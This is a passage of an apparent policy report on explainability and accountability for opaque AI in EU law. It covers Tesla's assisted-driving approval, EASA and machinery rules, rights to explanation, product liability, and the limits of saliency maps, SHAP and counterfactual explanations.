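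ETSC's main safety concern is that drivers rely too much on a system that usually works. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC's letter to the Commission, cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found in March that overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. The letter also cites two American investigations of FSD, one into running red lights and the other into failing to warn drivers when glare or something else impairs the cameras. RDW stresses that the European software differs from the American version, so these findings don't transfer directly. But ETSC (2026) also reports that Dutch drivers have filmed the system crossing solid lane lines, and that the Danish motoring association FDM found a serious error when it did its own assessment of the system.

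Governments disagreed mainly about speed. Claims Journal (2026), an insurance trade publication that carries Reuters reports, describes two functions. "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, and "Speed Offset" lets the car exceed the legal limit. Sweden objected. Estonia shared the concern but approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. ETSC (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026) called on member states to reject both functions.

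Tesla responds by citing 708 randomly chosen European driving samples in which its car exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This supports the claim that the car moves with traffic, but it can't show that speeding with traffic is as safe as keeping to the limit, and it doesn't address the legal objection.

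*L'Europe vote le 15 décembre sur le FSD de Tesla* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that Tesla's FSD broke the speed limit on 16 of 29 stretches of 30 km/h road in Brussels. A speed measurement is enough to establish such a failure but not its cause, because the system gets speed limits from both cameras and maps. It may have missed a sign, used an outdated map or exceeded the limit to keep up with traffic, and each of these would need a different fix.

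### The changes and the December vote

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, then Belgium and Denmark in June. According to Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, twelve member states had recognised it by early December, most recently Italy, but Germany had not.

To extend the approval to the whole EU, the European Commission needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee held no vote at two earlier meetings and that the Commission then moved the next one from 1 to 15 December. The committee may vote then. Jakobi writes that if the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

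Tesla made several concessions during the autumn. It dropped the name Full Self-Driving and cut the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10% above the limit, and the offset now resets to zero each time the car starts. Drivers now have to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, but according to a letter from the Commission, everyone involved still considers further technical changes necessary.

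France at first opposed the system but announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), it has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. ETSC still wants member states to vote no.

These concessions concern speed, driver attention, the name and monitoring. Some of them can make the network's mistakes less dangerous, since a slower car and a more attentive driver leave more time to correct a bad decision, but they don't make the network easier to understand. They also change the system that RDW tested, so the safety evidence from before the autumn applies to the current version only where the changes haven't affected the rest of its behaviour. An authority has to confirm that with new tests.

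The vote could also affect other manufacturers. If the EU authorises the system, Article 40 of Regulation 2018/858 requires the Commission to start adapting the rules, which ETSC expects to mean amending R171. RDW's unpublished test results could then influence what every carmaker may offer. ETSC has asked for public discussions before any vote, where RDW could share its test methods and failure rates without disclosing Tesla's software.

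## What do the aviation and machinery rules require?

Aviation and machinery rules deal with explanations and decision records more directly than vehicle law does. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs and drafts safety rules, has set out detailed objectives for what an AI system should explain to pilots and air traffic controllers, though these are still guidance and proposals. The new machinery regulation requires certain machines to record data about their safety decisions and, where relevant, to inform operators of their planned actions and the reasons for them. These duties are binding and apply from 20 January 2027.

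### Two kinds of explanation in aviation

EASA issued its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021 and extended it in a concept paper in March 2024. The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing.

EASA separates explanations by audience. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators want to see how the model works inside, so that they can find errors or reconstruct an accident. Pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers need something simpler that helps them with the task in hand. How much they need depends on how they share the work with the system:

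| EASA level | Example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: helps the user perceive | A better display of nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B: helps the user decide | A tool that suggests where to divert | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A and 2B: works with the user | An assistant that prepares the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate with the system |
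| 3A: acts alone, but the user can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B: has no user | A fully autonomous flight | None |

Engineers and investigators need explanations at every level of automation. A fully autonomous aircraft would have no pilot to inform, but investigators would still have to find the cause of any crash.

### What engineers and investigators should get

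The developer first identifies who needs explanations, what each group needs and which methods can provide it. For image networks, EASA mentions methods such as heat maps of the pixels that most influenced an output, but only as illustrations, because research is still changing the field.

The system should also indicate the confidence level of its outputs and monitor whether it is operating under the conditions it was designed for. If a landing aid was trained only on daylight images of runways, for example, the monitor should detect unfamiliar images at dusk and warn the pilot, whose training should cover what to do next. The warning doesn't explain the system's outputs, but it gives the pilot a reason not to rely on them.

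EASA wants an AI system to leave records so that airlines can check that crews use it safely, manufacturers can notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and investigators can reconstruct accidents. Investigators need the sequence of inputs and outputs, and signs that communication between the user and the system had broken down. An airborne system needs crash-resistant storage for this data. The recorders in cars, by contrast, don't have to keep the images that a driving network received.

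EASA acknowledges that its development process may not reveal enough about the inner design of a neural network. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, it expects extra safety measures where full insight into a model is not possible. Component levels in aviation reflect the consequences of failure, with A as the most critical. EASA will at first accept no machine-learning component at level A or B, so the explanation objectives apply, for now, only to less critical functions.

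### What pilots and controllers should get

EASA's objectives for users cover five properties of an explanation.

| Property | Objective | EASA's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Users can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | Give the goal, the factors and their weights, the data sources, any trade-offs and the assumptions behind the training |
| Presentation | Clear and unambiguous | Make it understandable in the context of the task |
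| Level of detail | Suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system | Keep it short when time is short, and let users adjust it where possible |
| Timing | Suits the urgency and the user's needs, with more available on request | Inform the crew before an action that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear |
| Reliability | The explanation is valid | None |

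Suppose a tool advises a pilot to divert to Lyon. It might explain that Lyon is the nearest airport with a long enough runway and, according to a 14:00 report, acceptable weather. The pilot could check the runway and notice that a newer weather report has arrived. But the explanation might still be unfaithful, since the network may have chosen Lyon only because most crews in its training data landed there.

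The objective on validity should rule out such an explanation, but it is only one sentence long, and EASA doesn't suggest how to meet it. EASA gives far more guidance on the level of detail, which is easier to get right. It also reasons that users who trust a system may accept less detail, which is questionable because a pilot who trusts the system too much may be the one who most needs a reason to check it.

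### From guidance to aviation rules

The concept paper isn't binding, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA already uses the paper's objectives in special conditions and other project documents, so a manufacturer may have to meet them before any general rule exists.

In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The drone blog 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* describes a provision on human-centred design that includes explanations for users. According to the blog, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 but excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep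 learning in service.

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will connect these general specifications to existing aviation law. EASA's terms of reference for the project list the regulations the agency intends to amend, including those on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes.

EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds level 3 systems and more AI techniques. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described both this draft and NPA 2025-07 as proposals.

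The AI Act's instruction to take the high-risk requirements into account already covered some aviation rules. The 2026 amending regulation widened this legal basis by extending the instruction to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, without changing who certifies aircraft or how. The instruction is worded as weakly as in vehicle law, but aviation is further ahead in practice because EASA has already drafted specifications to put the requirements into effect.

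### What machines must record and communicate

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces a 2006 directive. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, cites autonomous anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that can affect a machine's safety.

Annex III of the regulation has special rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and allow people to correct it at any time. They must also allow data to be recorded on how software that performs a safety function makes safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for one year after collection. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions must remain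 available for five years after each upload.

The regulation doesn't specify which data describe a decision-making process. Suppose a driverless forklift hits a worker. A minimal record might show that its detector gave a score of 0.31 for a person being present, below the threshold of 0.5, and that the software never sent a brake command. This would point to the detector rather than the brakes. But, as with the car, nobody could rerun the network to investigate the low score unless the record included the camera image. After eighteen months, the manufacturer might still know which software version was running but have deleted the data on its decisions.

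These records serve only to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine complies with Annex III. The regulation doesn't itself entitle an injured worker or their employer to see them.

Annex III's rules on ergonomics also include a duty to explain. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what it is going to do and why". Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are less explicit. But the forklift's manufacturer could probably meet the Annex III duty with a display that reads "stopping, person ahead". The operator would then know why the forklift is stopping, but not why the network classified the shape ahead as a person.

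### Which machines need independent assessment

A notified body must assess any safety component that has self-evolving behaviour and uses machine learning to perform a safety function, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. The same rule applies if such a system is part of a machine and the supplier hasn't marketed it separately, but the assessment then covers only the system.

"Self-evolving" clearly covers a forklift that keeps learning in the warehouse, but it is less clear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer could argue that such a network no longer evolves. An authority could reply that the network's behaviour evolved during training, without an engineer writing the rules, and that the word "partially" supports a broad reading.

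A network doesn't become easier to understand when it stops learning. On the narrow reading, the forklift's detector could fall outside the recording duty even if it is just as opaque as one that keeps learning. The broad reading fits the purpose of the duty better, since authorities have the same difficulty reconstructing a decision whether or not the network is still learning.

### How the AI Act's requirements will reach machines

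The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the machinery regulation. In return, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the machinery regulation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

Besides Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, the new requirements must reflect Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring after the sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so the Commission will have to reconcile that period with the machinery regulation's one year. EUROGIP points out that the practical effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The Parliament or the Council can block the acts by objecting within two months, and either can extend that period by another two.

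The delegated acts could make the meaning of "self-evolving" less important. They will cover every AI system in machinery that meets the high-risk test in Article 6(1), which applies whether or not the system keeps learning. Devices that detect people are in a part of the machinery regulation's Annex I that requires a notified body unless the manufacturer applies harmonised standards in full. If the Commission treats these devices as it treats toys, they will be high-risk whichever procedure the manufacturer chooses. The forklift's detector could then need logs even if its network no longer learns.

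The list omits Article 26, which covers deployers, so the company that runs the warehouse would have no AI-specific duties under these acts. General workplace safety law would still apply.

Until the machinery regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show compliance with the new requirements. So far, only the quality management standard is available.

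### Collision avoidance in the air and in a warehouse

The two sets of rules can be compared on a function that both sectors use:

| | Aircraft, under EASA's 2024 guidance | Forklift, under the machinery regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the operator | Objectives on content, detail, timing and validity | Planned actions and the reasons for them, where relevant |
| Content of the record | Inputs, outputs and interactions with the user | Data on the safety-related decision process |
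| Retention | No fixed period | One year, or five for the log of software versions |
| Intended users of the record | The airline, the manufacturer and accident investigators | National authorities checking compliance |

Suppose a neural network in a cockpit advises the pilot, 25 seconds before a collision, to climb. Reading an explanation would take time the pilot needs for the manoeuvre, and EASA accepts that a real-time explanation has no benefit in such a situation. The pilot would have to rely on earlier training and could get a fuller explanation after landing. Neither would be likely to help the pilot catch a mistake in this advice, so the record matters more.

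Engineers can also prepare for such mistakes by defining the system's operating conditions precisely. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies EASA's approach to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and defines the network's operating conditions in more detail than others had for the same use. An investigator could use this definition to check whether the engineers had planned for a particular encounter. But EASA may not accept a neural network at all in a system this critical, since conventional software that tells pilots how to avoid a collision generally has to meet level B.

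The forklift's operator has even less time. A light on the floor showing the planned path would probably protect people better than an explanation of that path, and the record would help only after an accident.

Explanations are more useful when a tool predicts further ahead. Suppose an air traffic control system predicts no conflict between two aircraft over the next ten minutes, on the assumption that one will level off at 9,000 metres. If the screen shows that assumption, a controller who has just cleared that aircraft to climb higher can see the mistake and separate the two in time. A record of the assumption would help an investigator, but only after the aircraft had come too close.

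## Who can demand an explanation after harm or a disputed decision?

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-based decisions, but this right rarely helps a patient harmed by a medical device or a cyclist hit by a self-driving car. The AI Act's right covers stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and the right in data protection law mainly covers decisions without human involvement. An injured person will usually do better by suing the manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive. A court can then order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can sometimes presume that the product was defective even if nobody can explain the model's output.

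### Article 86 of the AI Act

The current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. A person can demand an explanation if all of these conditions are met:

- A deployer made a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III.
- The decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.
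- They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank that refused a loan might say that the system's score fell below the bank's minimum, that an employee saw no reason to depart from it, and that two missed payments counted most. The applicant has no claim against the company that built the system. Article 86 doesn't mention the model's inner workings, but the bank can hardly give the main elements of its decision if it doesn't know which facts lowered the score.

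In Sovrano and colleagues' view, these explanations are meant to let people use other rights, such as contesting the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, also wants explanations that let consumers challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

The X-ray tool is high-risk because of Annex I, so patients generally can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation of its output. Annex III includes AI that sets health insurance prices, so a cancer patient could demand an explanation for a higher premium but not for a scan placed at the bottom of the queue. Annex III also includes emergency patient triage, so Article 86 might cover a tool intended to decide whom emergency doctors see first, but probably not one that sorts routine scans for reading.

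Road users are in a similar position because the car's driving network also comes under Annex I. Annex III lists AI safety components used in managing road traffic, but under point 2, which Article 86 excludes. Even if the right were extended to cars, a cyclist hit by a privately owned car might have nobody to ask, because people who use AI for personal purposes are not deployers.

It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which predates the 2026 amendments, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. The postponement of the high-risk duties may not affect that date, because Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties.

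### The right to an explanation in data protection law

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, assumes that this exception mainly concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows organisations to make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Decisions that use health data require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

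In December 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. The agency only calculated a score, and a bank then decided whether to lend. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided explaining its score by leaving the lending decision to the bank, which didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

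*SCHUFA* didn't settle how much a company must explain. That question arose after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but this information suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers to check Dun & Bradstreet's explanation.

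In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, so that she can understand which data it used and contest the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. The company can't refuse to explain because its calculations are complex. The Court suggested that telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

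This standard is hard to meet with an opaque model because the explanation must accurately reflect what the company "actually applied". The Court's suggestion, known as a counterfactual explanation, is easier to provide because the company only has to change the inputs and rerun the model, but it can mislead. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. If the model is complex, it may reject her again because she is two years older, or even because she has saved more than $14,000. The advice was correct for her original data, but she could not tell which changes to that data would make it wrong.

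A useful counterfactual for an X-ray is harder to find. A hospital could truthfully tell a patient that changing a few thousand pixels would have raised the score, but the patient couldn't use that information. It would be much more helpful to know that the score would have been 0.8 instead of 0.1 if the image had looked like it came from a fixed scanner.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that the details were trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company in this position must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets, as Austria's did. Having an authority or court review the information is a good solution to secrecy, but it doesn't make a complex network easier to explain.

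### When a clinician is involved

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on" automated processing. If a radiologist reads a scan and concludes that there is no tumour, the decision isn't solely automated, even if a low score influenced it. The hospital can then argue that it doesn't have to explain the tool's logic. It couldn't rely on this argument if radiologists signed off low-scoring scans without opening them, because data protection authorities don't count token human involvement. *SCHUFA* might help a patient whose radiologist relied heavily on the score. But that case concerned contracts, and a radiologist can check the score against the image, while the bank had no comparable way to check the agency's score.

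The patient has a better argument about the queue, because the tool decides the order and nobody reviews it until someone opens the scan. A patient whose scan waited for weeks could argue that the ordering was a solely automated decision with a significant effect. The hospital would reply that sorting is only a preparatory step and that the wait depends on how many radiologists are working, and neither judgment settles who is right.

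The AI Act requires human oversight of the X-ray tool, but the more seriously a hospital takes that oversight, the weaker the patient's claim to an explanation under the GDPR becomes. This is reasonable if the radiologist formed an independent opinion and can give reasons for it, but harder to defend if the radiologist simply trusted the tool's score.

Even without a right to an explanation, patients can request a copy of their personal data under Article 15. This should include the X-ray and probably the tool's score, since the Court treated the credit profile Dun & Bradstreet generated as data the customer could access. In a 2023 case, the Court also held that a patient who suspected a dentist of malpractice could get a first copy of the medical records for free.

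The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in late 2025, in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus from the AI Act amendments. Legislators had not adopted them by early December 2026, so the wording that the Court interpreted still applies. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft of the Council's position appeared to drop the changes. The Council announced its final position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still has to negotiate with the Parliament. The Parliament has paused its own talks because of divisions in its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

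### The Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces liability rules from 1985. After a correction in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It will therefore apply to newly supplied X-ray tools well before the AI Act's high-risk duties do.

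The directive treats software as a product, apart from free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data. It doesn't cover a refused loan or discrimination as such.

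A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts consider its design and instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective, so a patient can't win merely because a newer network would have found a tumour that the older one missed.

The law firm CMS notes that many respondents to the consultation before the directive saw the burden of proof as an obstacle. An opaque model makes the problem worse, because the patient may have to show what is wrong inside it. The directive addresses this first through disclosure of evidence and then through presumptions.

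Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer can't refuse simply because the evidence contains trade secrets, but the court can take measures to keep them confidential.

Article 10 lets the claimant rely on presumptions in five situations. The right-hand column applies them to the X-ray tool.

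| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer doesn't disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds error rates for portable scanners |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | Defect | The instructions omit a known weakness |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect | The tool gives every scan a score of zero |
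| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The tool overlooks tumours, and a patient gets a late diagnosis |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Test results suggest a fault that nobody can trace in the network |

The last situation matters most for opaque models. Recital 48 gives the example of a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The directive doesn't define "likely", but it presumably means less than full proof, or the presumption would be pointless. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

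If a self-driving car drives into a clearly visible barrier in good weather, a court could find an obvious malfunction without knowing why the network steered that way. If the car hits a cyclist who appeared suddenly from behind a van, the malfunction is less obvious, and the crash recorders may not have stored the images the network received. The cyclist would then have to ask the court to order disclosure of any images the manufacturer had kept.

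### Claims against hospitals and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers manufacturers and some other companies in the supply chain, but not a hospital that only uses the X-ray tool. A hospital that builds its own network may count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. However, the directive also requires commercial activity, and it is unclear whether a public hospital's use would qualify.

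If a patient claims that the hospital used the tool carelessly, for example by setting no maximum wait, national law applies. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. A Council of the EU negotiating text describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so. Patients suing a hospital must therefore rely on whatever help national courts offer with disclosure and proof.

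### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital buys the X-ray tool in January 2027. In March, a patient has a chest X-ray on a portable scanner. The tool gives the image a score of 0.08 and puts it at the bottom of the queue. Because of a backlog, a radiologist doesn't open it for eleven weeks. The radiologist sees a tumour at once, but by then it has spread.

The patient should start by promptly making a GDPR request to the hospital for the image, the score and the times. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the hospital may delete its logs much sooner. Even the AI Act's logging rules, once they apply, guarantee only that logs are kept for six months. Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive might not help with missing logs, because it covers evidence held by the defendant, here the manufacturer.

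A visible tumour, a very low score and an eleven-week wait should make the claim plausible. The patient can then ask the court to order disclosure of test results for each type of scanner, descriptions of the training data and complaints from other hospitals. An expert might also need access to the network to run it on altered versions of the image. The court could let only the expert see confidential material.

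The court can also require the manufacturer to present its evidence in an easily understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. It might ask for a table of missed cancers by scanner type instead of a database of test images. This is the closest the directive comes to a duty to explain, but the manufacturer only has to present evidence it already has, so it doesn't have to work out why the network gave a score of 0.08.

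The missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, because the manufacturer never claimed that the tool would find every cancer. But suppose the disclosed tests show that it misses 10% of cancers on images from fixed scanners and 40% on images from portable ones, and that the manufacturer knew this and left it out of the instructions. That omission probably breaches the medical device rules on stating residual risks, so the court would presume a defect.

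The figures also help with causation. If the tool had handled portable images as well as the others, it would still have missed 10 of those 40 cancers. The share of misses due to the weakness is therefore:

(40 − 10) / 40 = 75%

So the tool would probably have flagged this scan if it had worked equally well on portable images. The manufacturer could object that any tool would miss more tumours on portable images because their quality is poorer. And if the tool had missed only 12 cancers in 100 on portable images, working equally well on them would have avoided (12 − 10) / 12, or about 17%, of those misses, which would hardly make a causal link likely.

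The patient also has to show that an earlier reading would have made a medical difference. The English trial's average results are weak evidence of how an eleven-week delay affected one patient, so medical experts would have to estimate how far the tumour had grown by March. The presumption for typical damage could help the patient here, but this part of the dispute does not depend on the AI's opacity.

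To rebut the presumptions, the manufacturer could alter the image to look as if it came from a fixed scanner and run the network again. If the score stayed at 0.08, that would suggest the scanner wasn't to blame. If the tool used a simple points formula, the manufacturer could show exactly which points the scan didn't get. With an opaque network, the manufacturer has to rely on experiments like this one. If they are inconclusive, the presumptions stand and the manufacturer pays damages.

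The manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the patient by blaming the hospital's backlog, though it may be able to recover some of the compensation from the hospital under national law. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude that defence, and it would fail here anyway because the manufacturer's own tests had revealed the weakness. Even without those tests, the defence would be weak, because it applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect, and a trial in a second hospital might have revealed it.

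Manufacturers can therefore keep selling opaque models, but they bear more of the cost when nobody can establish why a model failed, which may take the form of compensation, higher insurance premiums or more thorough testing. The patient still bears the loss from an ordinary miss. If the tests had shown the same error rate on both types of scanner, the claim would probably fail, and the patient would still not know why the tool overlooked the tumour.

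## How faithfully can an opaque model be explained?

No existing method can give a complete and faithful account of why a large neural network produced a particular output. Researchers can answer narrower questions, such as which pixels a score is sensitive to, or what change to the input would have altered the result. Those answers can be correct and still mislead people who take them for the model's reasons. In the case of the missed tumour, an expert could test whether the portable scanner lowered the score, but could not trace how the network produced the value 0.08.

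### Saliency maps

A saliency map, such as the coloured patch on the X-ray tool's scans, marks the pixels that influenced an image model's output. The simplest kind uses gradients. The software runs the scan through the network to get a score, then works backwards through the layers to calculate, for each of the million pixels, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It colours the pixels for which the calculated change is largest.

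A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. If a large nodule has already pushed the score to 0.99, brightening one of its pixels makes almost no difference, so the map may leave the nodule uncoloured. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients as it fades the image in from a blank one. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of single pixels, which produces a smooth patch. Guided Backpropagation drops negative values as it works backwards through the network, which gives sharper pictures.

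A saliency map can look sharp and still be unfaithful to the model, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end, and checked whether the maps changed. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that describes what a network has learned should look very different in both tests.

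Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the team had randomised several parts of the network, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels it marked as raising or lowering the score.

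An edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and probably any nodule on an X-ray, so a saliency map that mostly traces edges could look plausible to a radiologist even if the network had learned nothing. It is easy to test whether a map depends on the network's weights, and a notified body could reasonably ask for this test if a manufacturer presents saliency maps as explanations. Passing is only a minimum, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong area.

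*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with areas that radiologists had outlined. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located abnormalities less accurately than radiologists did, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. The benchmark measures whether a map points to the disease, whereas a faithful map shows what the network used. If a network bases its score on how portable-scanner images look, a faithful map should miss the tumour. A poor match can therefore result from a problem with either the map or the network, and a radiologist can't tell which from the map alone.

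### SHAP

SHAP starts with a model's average output. It takes the difference between that average and the output for one case, and divides it among the features of the case, using a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players:

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Φⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j, and d is the number of features. The sum runs over every set J of the other features, and |J| is the size of J. In the usual version, v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J keep this patient's values and the rest take values from other patients. The formula amounts to fixing the patient's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when feature j is fixed.

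Take an invented tool that scores patients on only two facts, and suppose the four kinds of patient are equally common:

| | Smoker | Non-smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| No nodule | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average score is 0.4. A smoker with a nodule scores 0.8, so SHAP has 0.4 to divide. Fixing only the nodule gives an average of 0.6, and fixing only the smoking history gives 0.5. With two features, the fraction in the formula is always ½:

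Nodule: ½ × (0.6 − 0.4) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.25

Smoking: ½ × (0.5 − 0.4) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.15

The values add up to 0.4, as they should. Without the smoking history, the same patient's score would fall by 0.4, from 0.8 to 0.4, but a doctor might conclude from the SHAP value that it would fall by only 0.15. For patients without a nodule, smoking makes no difference to the score. The SHAP value combines these situations, so although it is calculated correctly, it doesn't measure how much the score would change for this patient.

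This helps explain how SHAP could mislead people despite receiving top marks for faithfulness in the ranking by Sovrano and colleagues. They also assumed exact SHAP values when giving those marks. An exact calculation needs the average output for every possible set of features, and 20 features have more than a million sets. For an image with a million pixels, software has to group pixels or estimate from samples. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that approximation can make SHAP less faithful.

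### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a nearby input for which the model gives a different result. Suppose the two-fact tool flags every patient who scores above 0.5. The smoker with a nodule scores 0.8 and is flagged, while a non-smoker with a nodule scores 0.4 and isn't. The flag therefore depends on smoking, which a reader might have missed from the modest SHAP value of 0.15. An investigator might also run a counterfactual test after a car crash, by removing the shadow on the road from the input and rerunning the car's network.

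Strictly defined, a counterfactual is the input closest to the original that gets a different result. If a program finds it, the user learns that every closer input gets the same result as the original. In practice, programs search by trial and error and return a close input, without a guarantee that nothing is closer. The user then learns the result for only one other input, as the loan applicant did.

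### When explanations add information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025, revised November 2026) examines mathematically whether an explanation of one output gives the user any information about the model beyond the output itself. Explanations from several common methods do so only if the model is simple enough and the user knows that it is.

Suppose a doctor knows what type of model a tool uses but not its parameters. Once the doctor has seen one patient's score, only models that would give this patient the same score remain possible. Call this set P. The explanation may exclude some of them, which leaves a set E. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample S of patients:

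Pr( E|S ⊊ P|S ) > 0

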